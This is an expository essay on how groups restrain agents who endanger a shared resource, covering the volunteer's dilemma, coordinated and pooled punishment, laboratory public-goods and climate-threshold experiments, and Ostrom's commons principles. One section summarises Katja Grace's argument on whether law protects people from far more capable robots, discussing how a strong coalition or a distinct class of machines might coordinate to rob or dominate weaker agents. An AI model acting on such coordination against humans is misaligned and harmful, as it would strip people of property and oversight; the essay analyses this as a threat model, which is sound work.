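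"Enforced altruism in insect societies" (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee and nine wasp species to test why workers refrain from laying eggs. If they refrained mainly out of concern for kin, fewer should lay in species whose workers are more closely related, whereas if policing were the reason, fewer should lay where nestmates destroy more of the workers' eggs. The results supported policing, because fewer workers laid in species that removed their eggs more effectively. Workers were more likely to lay in species where they were more closely related, because policing there was weaker. A comparison of ten species can't rule out every other explanation, but the pattern is what one would expect if workers evolved not to waste effort on eggs that others would eat.

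When policing fails, a lineage can outlive the colonies it destroys, as one lineage of the Cape honeybee of South Africa has done. Around 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees into the range of another subspecies, and the descendants of a single Cape worker began to invade that subspecies' colonies. These workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and the host workers fail to remove many of the eggs. The invaders multiply but do little of the colony's work, so the colony dwindles and dies. By then some of the invaders have moved to another colony, and the lineage has survived the loss of many hosts.

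## Who has a reason to resist, and can resisters act together?

Every agent that depends on a shared environment has a reason to want reckless agents stopped, but not always a reason to help stop them. Honeybee workers police one another with almost no effort. For agents who depend on a computer network or a legal order, helping is often harder to justify, because stopping a reckless agent may take a lot of resources and each agent can leave the work to others.

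### When one resister is enough

In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published a model of this choice called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N agents depend on an environment, and each will lose U if nobody defends it. Any one of them can save it for all by giving up K, which is less than U. An agent does best to act if it expects nobody else to, and to wait if it expects someone else will.

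There are N Nash equilibria in which exactly one agent acts and the others wait. But identical agents who can't communicate have no way to decide which of them should act. The usual prediction for them is another equilibrium, in which every agent acts with the same probability.

Let q be the probability that an agent holds back. An agent that acts loses K for certain. An agent that waits loses U if all N − 1 others hold back too, which has probability q^(N−1). Agents will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, so

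K = U q^(N−1), which gives q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). If an agent loses a fifth as much by acting as it would if nobody acted, the results are as follows.

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

As more agents depend on an environment, it becomes more likely that none of them acts, which counts against the idea that an environment is safe because many rely on it. But the chance that nobody acts never exceeds K/U, the burden of resisting as a fraction of the loss, and it depends far more on that fraction than on the number of agents. If the burden is 1% of the loss, the chance stays below 1% even with a million agents, whereas a burden of 90% makes it about 90% with only a hundred.

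A more serious threat raises U, but it can also raise K. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment in which people were no more likely to punish serious violations than minor ones, and worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious.

People seem to cope with large groups better than the formula predicts. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports an experiment with 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could steal 50 units of money from each of two or five others, and any victim could pay 25 to recover everyone's money. The formula predicts a 75% chance that at least one victim acts when there are two victims, and a 58% chance when there are five.

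Individual victims acted less often in the larger groups, 24% of the time instead of 47%, but the researchers found no significant fall in how often at least one victim acted. If victims act independently, at least one will act in about 72% of cases when there are two who each act 47% of the time, and in about 75% when there are five who each act 24% of the time. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this as the typical experimental result, with each person less likely to volunteer in a larger group but the group usually no less likely to produce a volunteer.

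### When the damage is divided

The limit on inaction holds only if U stays the same as the group grows. It does when each agent suffers the full loss, such as when a network they all need goes down. But in a fishery, each crew bears less of a given loss of fish when more crews share it. If total damage D falls equally on N agents, each loses D/N, so K/U rises in proportion to N.

In the earlier example, the damage is 100 and stopping it costs 5. In a group of 5, the reckless agent has four victims, who lose 20 each, and the formula (with N = 4) gives about a 16% chance that none of them acts. In a group of 10, nine victims lose 10 each, and the chance is about 46%. In any group of more than 20, each victim loses less than the 5 it costs to act, so purely self-interested victims never act. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann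 and Przepiorka, 2015) calls a situation like this a "missing hero dilemma".

People sometimes punish a thief against their own interest. In a laboratory test of both dilemmas, with three equally placed victims, somebody punished the thief in 73% of cases in the volunteer's dilemma and 44% in the missing hero dilemma. The researchers attribute the 44% to a taste for punishing cheats. Agents without that taste, or some concern for the other victims, would have let the thief go.

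The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory of groups on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), he explains that a member who acts for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, but only a millionth in a group of a million. He concluded that large groups often fail to pursue even interests that all their members share. For instance, consumers would gain by opposing laws that let producers charge more, but there is no major country where most of them belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

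The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute them. She and Olson can both be right, because they have different goods in mind. Olson's pessimism about large groups is justified if each member's benefit shrinks as others join. Otherwise, a large group needs no more volunteers than a small one and has more people to draw them from. Anyone who relies on the other users of an environment to defend it therefore needs to know whether each user's benefit from preventing the damage shrinks as the number of users grows.

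### One agent with more at stake

When damage is spread unevenly, one agent may lose enough to resist alone, even if the average agent would not. Suppose that one of the hundred agents in the example bears 10 of the 100 units of damage, and the others bear about 0.9 each. That agent would be 5 units better off if it stopped the act alone, so it would do this even if it expected no help. The others would have no reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", and saw it in military alliances and international organisations, where the members with the most at stake carry a disproportionate share of the burden.

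Unequal stakes can also settle who should act when several agents could. *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) tested this in a laboratory. According to a University of Oxford summary, *How communities effectively punish antisocial behaviour* (2013), 120 volunteers played in groups of four, where one player could take 70 tokens from each of the other three. At first, any victim could pay 30 tokens to recover everyone's money. About 35% of victims did so, almost exactly the share the formula predicts.

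The researchers then raised the cost to 40 tokens for two of the victims and left it at 30 for the third, the "strong" player. Strong players recovered the money in 83% of cases. Although acting was no cheaper for anyone, the groups dealt with cheats more reliably than before because it was clear who should act. This also deterred cheating. When the researchers added a 40-token penalty for cheats who were caught, cheating fell as much in these groups as it did with a 120-token penalty in groups of equals.

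This outcome is only one equilibrium of the game. In another, all three victims choose at random whether to act, and the strong player acts only about 13% of the time. The weak players will choose at random only if they seriously doubt that anyone else will act, so the strong player must usually do nothing. But Przepiorka and Diekmann note that this equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable, whereas the one in which the strong player acts alone is.

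Groups may need practice before they can rely on a strong player to act. In the 2018 experiment, strong players acted less often in groups with five victims than in groups with two, and the gap nearly closed only after ten rounds. In the last five rounds, they acted 84% of the time in the larger groups and 90% in the smaller. Victims can't learn through repeated rounds if the first reckless act would destroy the environment.

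Relying on one strong defender is also risky. If that agent is the reckless one, or the reckless agent disables it first, the others may not resist because they still expect the defender to do so.

### More agents, more reckless ones

A larger group is also more likely to include an agent that tries something reckless. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being reckless, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one reckless agent, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100).

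The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several agents can take a step alone, the agent most inclined to take it decides for everybody, and that agent need not be malicious. Suppose a hundred laboratories each judge whether a new organism is safe to release, and all make honest errors. Even if ninety-nine correctly decide against release, the one that most underestimates the danger may go ahead. Fear of resistance does little to prevent this, because a laboratory that sees no danger has no reason to expect resistance.

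We can combine this with the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose again that an agent loses a fifth as much by resisting as it would if nobody resisted, and that the other agents treat each reckless attempt as a separate dilemma. The chance that at least one attempt goes unopposed is then about 1.6% with 10 agents and 18% with 100. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of attempts, because the chance that a given attempt goes unopposed rises only from 16% to 20%.

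The unilateralist's curse can affect resisters too. If any one agent can stop or punish another on its own, the most suspicious agent decides what deserves punishment. A large group may then suppress harmless conduct as well as reckless conduct.

### Threats that only many together can stop

One agent can report a thief, but it usually takes many to blockade a powerful state or cut off a large part of a network. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) extends the volunteer's dilemma to such cases, where at least k of N agents must act for the effort to succeed. Each agent that acts loses c either way, and if the effort fails, all N agents lose a larger amount, a.

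If k is 2 or more and nobody else is acting, an agent that acts alone pays c and loses a anyway. Universal inaction is therefore a Nash equilibrium, however great the danger. But if exactly k agents are acting, any of them that dropped out would save c and lose a, so successful resistance is an equilibrium too. Every agent, including those that pay c, prefers it to universal inaction. This is a coordination problem, in which each agent's best choice depends on what it expects others to do, so if all agents expect no resistance, none will resist.

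Agents who are unsure what the others will do have a weak incentive to join, because one agent's help makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 others act. Suppose that six of ten agents must act, and that each of the other nine acts independently with the same probability. The chance that exactly five of them act is at most 26%, which it reaches when that probability is 5/9, so an agent would join only if c were less than about a quarter of a. If six agents could make a firm agreement instead, each would know that the effort would fail without it, and would join whenever c was less than a.

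Such an agreement is hard to reach because each of the six would rather be one of the four who stay idle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a subgroup acting for everyone would harm itself if it punished free riders by stopping its efforts.

*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that succeed if a certain fraction of members take part, where members have private information. As the group grows, the chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction falls. Resistance is most likely to succeed when a few agents are enough, however large the group becomes.

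An organisation can't change which of the two limits a group approaches. But where the chance of success is heading towards zero, Battaglini and Palfrey (2023, working-paper version) find that a well-designed organisation slows the decline so much that even very large groups keep a fair chance. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, they find that when members can join over time, very large groups succeed almost at once or not at all, while smaller ones may gather some support and then stop short. So a reckless agent that can keep the first few resisters from finding one another may face little resistance from the rest.

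### Punishers who wait for support

People often coordinate resistance by finding out who is willing before anyone takes a risk. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observe that people in small societies gossip about wrongdoers and punish them only when most of the group thinks punishment is legitimate and likely to work. In earlier models, punishers attacked every cheat regardless of support, so when punishers were rare, they carried the whole burden and died out.

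In their own model, individuals meet in groups of 18 that last for 25 rounds on average. Punishers begin by giving up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If at least a certain number of others signal too, they cooperate and jointly punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do nothing more, and lose only what they gave up to signal. That amount has to be large enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Non-punishers cheat until a punishment takes place, and then cooperate to avoid another.

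Punishers also lose less as more individuals join in, because a heavily outnumbered target can do little harm. With m punishers, each loses 1/m² of what a lone punisher would lose. Four punishers therefore each lose a sixteenth of that amount, or a quarter of it in total.

When group members are unrelated, the model has two outcomes, as expected in a coordination problem. A population with no punishers is stable because a rare punisher is usually alone in its group, so signaling puts it at a disadvantage and achieves nothing. A mixture of punishers and non-punishers can also be stable, but only once punishers exceed a minimum share of the population. Punishers do better than non-punishers only in groups with exactly enough punishers, where each one is needed. Very few such groups exist when punishers are rare. When punishers are very common, most groups have more than enough, so an individual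 does better by leaving the punishing to others.

The mixture withstands second-order free riding. Boyd and his colleagues introduced individuals who respond to the signals by cooperating but never punish. These individuals replaced the original non-punishers, but the share of punishers stayed about the same because groups without enough of them still lost the benefits of cooperation.

In the model, punishers can get started if group members are slightly related, about as closely as in human foraging groups, because punishers then meet one another more often than they would by chance. When cooperation produces four times what the cooperator gives up, this lets punishers who need support from at most three others spread from very small numbers. Four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to secure about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could bring. Agents that don't tend to meet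 others like themselves would need another way to start.

The model assumes that the total burden of punishing falls as more punishers join. If it doesn't, punishers must be far more common before punishment becomes stable. The assumption is plausible for a physical fight, but less obviously so for, say, tracing an intruder through a network. The model also assumes that only the punishers can organise, though reckless agents with something to lose have a strong reason to punish them back. McCabe argues in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* that the result fails if cheats can punish too.

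### Paying for enforcement in advance

A group can also pay for enforcement before anybody misbehaves. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares two systems. Peer-punishers wait until somebody cheats, then fine the cheat at their own expense. Pool-punishers pay into a fund beforehand, much as taxpayers support a police force. The agents in the model adopt these strategies without planning, by copying those who earn more and occasionally trying another strategy at random.

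In the simulations, groups of five can take part in a joint project. Each participant can contribute 1 unit, which grows to 3 for the other participants to share. If all five contribute, each earns 2. Pool-punishers also pay 0.7 into the fund, so they earn only 1.3 even when there is nobody to fine.

Despite this expense, pool-punishers, who pay into the fund, can take over almost the whole population if they also fine second-order free riders, who contribute to the project but not to the fund. Without these fines, pool-punishers make up only about a seventh of the population in the long run, and there is little cooperation. In a population of 100 where nobody can set up a fund, about 94% end up as peer-punishers whether or not second-order free riders are punished. When the two systems compete, peer-punishers win unless second-order free riders are punished, in which case pool-punishers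 do.

The fund's advantage is that it shows who supports it. When everyone contributes to the project, there is no one to punish, so nobody can tell a peer-punisher from an agent that would never punish. Agents that would never punish can slowly multiply until cheats return and meet no resistance. With a fund, others can identify them at once because they haven't paid into it. This stability costs every agent about a third of its income.

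Fines for those who don't pay may also need to be severe. In a model where agents interact with neighbours, *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) found that a fund lasts only if the sanctions are heavy enough to stop second-order free riders from prevailing. As the sanctions grow, the fund switches abruptly from failing to succeeding. Real organisations use milder versions of these sanctions. Olson used the term "selective incentives" for rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member has paid its share. Some trade unions make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members journals and referrals. Olson thought large groups could hardly do without such incentives, and that the incentives usually take a long time to work out.

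It is harder to explain how enforcement begins. In the simulations of Sigmund and his colleagues, neither enforcement system becomes established unless agents can stay out of the project and earn a modest income alone. Once cheats have ruined the project, leaving becomes attractive, and cooperators can later start again among the few who return. If taking part is compulsory, only free riders remain in the long run. This is a serious limitation for environments such as the climate, which nobody can opt out of, though less so for a fishery, which a crew can leave.

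*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) reports that a punishment fund rarely emerges in very large populations, so even the freedom to leave may not be enough there. The paper proposes starting with a matching fund that rewards cooperators. Enforcement can then develop alongside the rewards, which eventually disappear. Enforcement may therefore still need help to get started, even if it can sustain itself once established.

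### Law as a promise to side with the victim

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, used similar reasoning to explain how law might protect weak agents from strong ones. She was responding to Hanson's view that law is people's best protection against far more capable robots. She had expected law to help only while AI was about as weak as people, but partly changed her mind.

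Grace started with a simple calculation. A machine would gain by seizing a person's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more to the machine than anything the person might produce with it. Once machines were much more productive than people, that could be true of almost everyone. But she argued that this calculation describes one powerful machine facing one person, and that the result may differ when there are many of each.

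In a multipolar world without law, the strongest coalition of agents takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The agents as a whole would be better off without this wasteful fighting, but whoever is strongest at any moment gains by continuing it. Law, in Grace's sense, offers a way out because the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller conflict. A strong agent that attacks a weak one then faces a group far stronger than itself.

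This explains why an agent might resist on behalf of a victim it doesn't need, which the victim's usefulness as a trading partner could not explain. It works best when there is an identifiable victim. When an act harms everyone a little, as slow pollution does, enforcers have no particular side to take and would need to enforce an agreed limit instead.

The enforcing majority, measured by power, might itself decide to rob a minority. Grace gave two reasons why this is difficult, and neither requires the agents to be human. One is that recruiting is risky. A plotter that breaks its commitment will be punished unless a majority joins it at the same time, so it must spread the plan widely without word reaching anyone who would call on the rest to punish it. Those it approaches could be punished for failing to report it, which gives them reason to refuse or expose it. The larger the conspiracy,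 the more likely others are to notice it and the more seriously they will take it.

If each recruit had an independent 5% chance of reporting the plan, a plot that needs 50 recruits would stay secret with a probability of only about 8%. A single informer can thus save a large group, just as a single reckless agent can endanger one in the unilateralist's curse. The threat of punishment for keeping quiet also serves the same purpose as the fines on second-order free riders in the models of prepaid enforcement.

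The other reason to resist is the fear of being robbed next, which Hanson had also relied on. In Grace's account, one successful robbery would lead everyone to expect more support for another, so many members of the majority that supported the first could expect to be among the later victims.

Even a small risk of being robbed later can outweigh the gain from robbing a minority now. Suppose that 100 agents own 1 unit each, and that 90 of them take everything from the other 10. Each robber gains about 0.11 units. If a robber then has more than a 10% chance of losing everything in a later attack, it would have done better on average to leave the minority alone. Grace acknowledged that some agents might feel sure of always being on the winning side. But the other agents' doubts would still make a majority harder to assemble.

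Grace was less certain how much these two causes contribute to the stability of present-day law. Most people would refuse to rob a helpless minority even if they could do so safely, so the fact that nobody loots the elderly may be evidence of compassion more than of how law works. People are also conformist, which protects whatever arrangement exists, although it might speed up a change once enough of them had shifted. Robots might lack both traits. Grace thought a better test was how societies treat people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She believed that law usually leaves them much better off than they would be without it, but said she had not looked into the evidence.

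Concentrated power weakens the argument. An agent stronger than all the others combined already has a majority and can ignore the law. If three agents together are as strong as everyone else, they can organise a takeover far more easily than millions could. But Grace did not think a large power gap between robots and people was itself the danger. If there were many very powerful robots, each would have as much trouble assembling a majority as people do now. The weak could still be safe, protected by the number of strong agents upholding the law.

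She was more worried about a clear dividing line. If society splits visibly into two kinds of agent, each member of the stronger kind can guess that the others will take its side, so they can act together without having to recruit one another, which could incriminate them. A clear line also weakens the fear of being robbed next, because agents who rob everyone on the other side can tell themselves that no similar line divides their own group and that the robbing will stop there.

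Like Hanson, Grace therefore wanted robots and people to live under the same laws. She also thought people would be safer among many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures than beside a single distinct class of machines. Trade and friendship between robots and people would also help, by making it harder to predict who would side with whom.

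## Do people restrain those who endanger a shared resource?

Unless a group sets up a fund or a police force, it depends on individuals who will accept a loss to stop someone else's misconduct. Researchers have looked for such people in the laboratory since the 1980s, usually with real money at stake, and have found many.

### Fining strangers

Most later experiments follow the design in Fehr and Gächter (2000), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. The two economists put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Students could keep their tokens or put any number of them into a joint project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the student who gave it. Each student would earn 32 tokens if all four contributed everything,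 but a student earned more by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

In half of the rounds, the students then saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Students knew that each set of rules would last exactly ten rounds, and they could not track what any one member did from one round to the next. Students who cared only about money would therefore never punish, and if everyone expected this, nobody would contribute.

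Some groups kept the same members throughout, while in other sessions the experimenters reshuffled the students at random after every round. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | All rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New groups each round, with punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
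| Same group throughout, with punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

The final round is the most informative because nobody could hope to influence later behaviour. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students still contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing when it was not.

Students also seem to have expected punishment for contributing little. Those who began without punishment raised their contributions in the first round that allowed it, even though they had to choose their contributions before anyone could punish them. Some of that rise may come from the fresh start, which tends to raise contributions in games like this, but contributions then stayed high instead of falling again. Even students who had usually given nothing contributed 10 to 12 tokens more once others could punish them.

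In groups that stayed together, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 penalty points on average, which took about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Students who received a penalty gave more in the next round 89% of the time in these groups and 78% of the time in groups whose members changed.

Students punished others even when they could not meet them again. In the reshuffled groups, the chance of facing the same three partners in the next round was below 0.05%, but not zero. Fehr and Gächter (1999), an earlier and longer version of the paper, describes a further test in which each student met every other student exactly once. Contributions and punishment did not differ significantly from those in the reshuffled groups. The motive appears to be anger. Free riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, which were stronger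 the further someone fell below the group's standard.

The argument's third premise requires that at least some agents gain by resisting. This is stricter than necessary for people, since many will punish a stranger at a net loss to themselves. That also helps explain why second-order free riding does less damage in groups of people than the theory predicts.

### Talk, fines and a resource that people can overuse

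The students in Zurich were deciding how much to contribute, and the worst they could do was contribute nothing. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied a resource that, like a fishery or a forest, can be overused. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later summarised the results in her Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States*.

In one experiment, eight people each divided their tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common resource whose return depended on how much the whole group put in. The group earned the most if it put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Game theory predicts that self-interested players will put in 64, or 8 each. Groups whose members could neither talk to nor fine one another earned even less than predicted.

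The researchers then let some groups talk face to face between rounds. Nobody could enforce a promise, and the players saw only the group's total use, so they could not tell who had cheated. Even so, they mostly kept their agreements, and their joint earnings rose greatly. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown offenders.

Other groups could not talk but could pay a fee to fine another player. They fined each other far more often than expected of self-interested players, and this reduced overuse. But they fined so much that the fees and fines outweighed the gain, and their net earnings fell substantially. A few of the fines looked like revenge by players who had been fined earlier.

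Groups that could talk and then chose to adopt a system of fines did best, earning 90% of the possible maximum after subtracting the fines. Because these groups chose the fines themselves, they may have been more cooperative than the others to begin with.

Talk may have produced most of the improvement in harvests. The magazine Reason compared harvests from a later resource experiment by projecting the average results onto six sessions of each kind. With neither talk nor punishment, the yield would be 530 tokens if every session did as badly as the worst one observed. Talk alone would yield 882 tokens, and talk combined with punishment would yield 902, only about 2% more.

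Juan-Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia who depended on real forests. After ten rounds without talk or rules, people in five villages could talk to one another. People in five other villages were instead given a rule that limited each person to the harvest that was best for the group. Each round, a player had a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection and a penalty, which the others would not see. According to Ostrom, villagers under this weakly enforced rule harvested more than those who could talk, even though nobody could enforce the promises made in conversation. Other researchers have also found that rules from outside can crowd out voluntary cooperation.

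### Punishment aimed at cooperators

Most of the early punishment experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and a punisher gave up one token to take three from someone else. The effect of punishment varied a lot between cities. The figures for six of them are again average contributions out of 20.

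| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students punished free riders with similar harshness in every city, but cities differed in how much students punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher had. In some cities, they punished these cooperators as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more of this "antisocial" punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering).

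Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Students who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, such as a wish to dominate and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A comparison of 16 groups of students does not establish causation. But private resistance worked best where law was already strong, which gives little reason to expect it to substitute for law where law is absent.

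The Zurich design also protects punishers from direct reprisals. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which people could retaliate against those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments led to retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. This result is consistent with McCabe's objection that coordinated punishment may fail once cheats can punish too. Nikiforakis's design is also closer to most real conflicts, in which a reckless agent can usually identify and harm those who oppose it.

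### Whether the gains cover the losses

Punishment costs both the punisher and the target money, so groups with punishment in the Zurich experiment at first earned less than groups without it. They were ahead from the fourth round onwards if their members stayed together, but only in the last two rounds if membership changed every round. By the final round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in stable groups and 10% in changing ones. Fehr and Gächter attribute the pattern to credibility, since people had to carry out some punishments before the threat alone was enough. Meanwhile, contributions in the groups without punishment kept falling.

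A longer game gives the threat of punishment more time to benefit the group. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in 2008 and found that punishment raised average earnings in the longer game. People who punish may still earn less than others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anna Dreber and her colleagues ran the same year, the option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most punished the least.

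Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 countries. On average, contributions were 0.77 standard deviations higher with punishment than without. The gap shrank to 0.57 after they adjusted for the likelihood that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. This moderate effect supports the view that the Zurich result was not due to chance.

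The effect varied widely between countries. It was 1.04 in ten Swiss samples and 0.81 in fifteen American ones, but only 0.03 in seven Russian ones. Punishment raised contributions more in countries where more people think others can be trusted. Balliet and Van Lange had considered the opposite possibility, that distrustful people would need punishment more because they would not otherwise expect anyone to contribute. But trust alone accounted for only 11% of the variation between results, and many countries supplied a single sample. Punishment also worked better when groups stayed together and when they played more rounds.

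Group size made no difference, but the groups had only three to seven members, so the experiments give little guidance about environments that hundreds or millions of agents depend on. Participants could also see exactly what each member had contributed, which is rarely possible when many people share a fishery or an atmosphere.

### When failure could cost everyone their savings

A free rider in these games makes the others poorer, but the game continues. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and his colleagues studied a danger to the whole group, with climate change in mind. Six players each started with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, they could each put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account, but they could not punish each other. If the account reached 120 euros, all the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew in advance.

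Players who paid their fair share of 20 euros kept the other 20 if their group succeeded. If a group failed because some players paid nothing, those players could expect to keep 4 euros when the risk of loss was 90%, since they had a 10% chance of keeping 40. They could expect to keep more if the risk was lower.

| Risk of loss if the group fails | Average savings after giving nothing and failing | Groups that reached the target, out of 10 |
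|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 |

At a risk of 10%, failing was the more profitable choice, and every group failed. At 50%, an average player would have done equally well whether the group succeeded or failed, and nine of the ten groups failed. At 90%, half of the groups still failed, even though every player stood to keep about five times as much if the group succeeded by equal sharing.

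Groups could fail because success required members to trust each other as well as fear the danger. When a threat takes several agents to stop, anyone who expects the others to fall short does best to give nothing. Severe and well-understood danger made collective restraint much more common but not reliable, even among six people who all knew the odds.

### Why an unknown threshold is worse

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise, but people who share a real environment seldom know how much damage it can take. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of such uncertainty on groups of ten players, who could propose targets and make pledges before contributing. Most groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, but most failed when they knew only the range in which it lay, and players then tended to contribute less than they had pledged. Uncertainty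 about the severity of the disaster made little difference.

As a simplified example, suppose ten crews share a fish stock that will collapse unless together they give up at least 100 tonnes of catch. If it collapses, each crew would lose the equivalent of 20 tonnes. If each of the other crews gives up 10 tonnes, the remaining crew can prevent the collapse by giving up 10 as well. If it gives up only 9, it keeps 1 more tonne but loses 20 when the stock collapses. So no crew gains by giving up less than its share when the others give up theirs.

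Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 tonnes. Within that range, each extra tonne of restraint lowers the risk of collapse by one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 tonnes to each crew and 2 tonnes to all ten together. They would all be better off if each gave up 15 tonnes, which would be enough to meet any possible threshold. But a crew gains only 0.2 tonnes for each tonne it gives up, so it does best to give up nothing, whatever the others do. In the only Nash equilibrium, all the crews keep fishing and the stock collapses.

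In general, let L be each agent's loss in a disaster, W the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, and c the cost of one unit of restraint. An extra unit within the range is worth L/W to the agent that provides it, so it is worth providing only if

L/W > c, or W < L/c

In the example, L is 20 and c is 1, so the range of possible thresholds must be narrower than 20 tonnes. Research that narrowed it from 100 tonnes to 50 would not change any crew's best choice, but narrowing it to 10 would. If the crews knew the threshold was between 95 and 105 tonnes, each could give up 10.5 tonnes and none would gain by giving up less.

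The formula also explains why uncertainty about the size of the disaster matters less. A loss equally likely to be 10 or 30 averages 20, so agents who care about average results have the same incentive as if the loss were certain to be 20.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction about width in 2014 by varying the range of uncertainty. Groups cooperated when uncertainty was below the dividing line and failed when it was above. Better science can therefore reduce uncertainty for a long time without affecting restraint, and then suddenly increase restraint once uncertainty falls below that line.

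An unknown threshold probably weakens resistance too, although these experiments did not allow punishment. The agent about to cross a known threshold is an obvious target, but when nobody knows where the threshold is, each agent can plausibly say that its own contribution is harmless, and the others cannot show that stopping it would save them.

### Communities that govern their own resources

Outside the laboratory, some communities have shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. Ostrom and her colleagues compared these cases with others in which users had failed. She first looked for particular rules that led to success but found too much variety, with 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. She then looked for broader features that the lasting systems had and the failures lacked, which she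 called design principles.

In the lasting systems, everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more. Most users can take part in changing the rules. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start very low and increase for repeat offenders. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government recognises their right to make rules. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the users' organisation belongs to larger ones.

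Several of these features address problems that appeared in the experiments. Sharing burdens in proportion to benefits reduces the temptation to leave the work to others. Monitoring lets people know whom to punish, while small first penalties and local arenas for disputes give offenders less reason to retaliate. The users can also talk and choose their own penalties, as the best-performing laboratory groups could.

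In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás published a review of 91 studies in which other researchers had tested the principles. Ostrom reports that in an earlier version, which covered more than 100 studies, two thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems had most of the features and that failed ones did not. Some of the researchers who disagreed had interpreted the principles rigidly and thought that successful communities were more flexible.

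This is good evidence that lasting restraint is possible without a central authority running everything, but weaker evidence that adopting the principles will produce it. Communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to protect a forest and to set up good rules. Wai Fung Lam's comparison of irrigation systems in Nepal has the same problem, because farmers were not assigned to systems at random. He found that systems run by farmers were in better physical condition, delivered more water to farmers at the far end and produced better harvests than those run by the government, even after he allowed for environmental differences.

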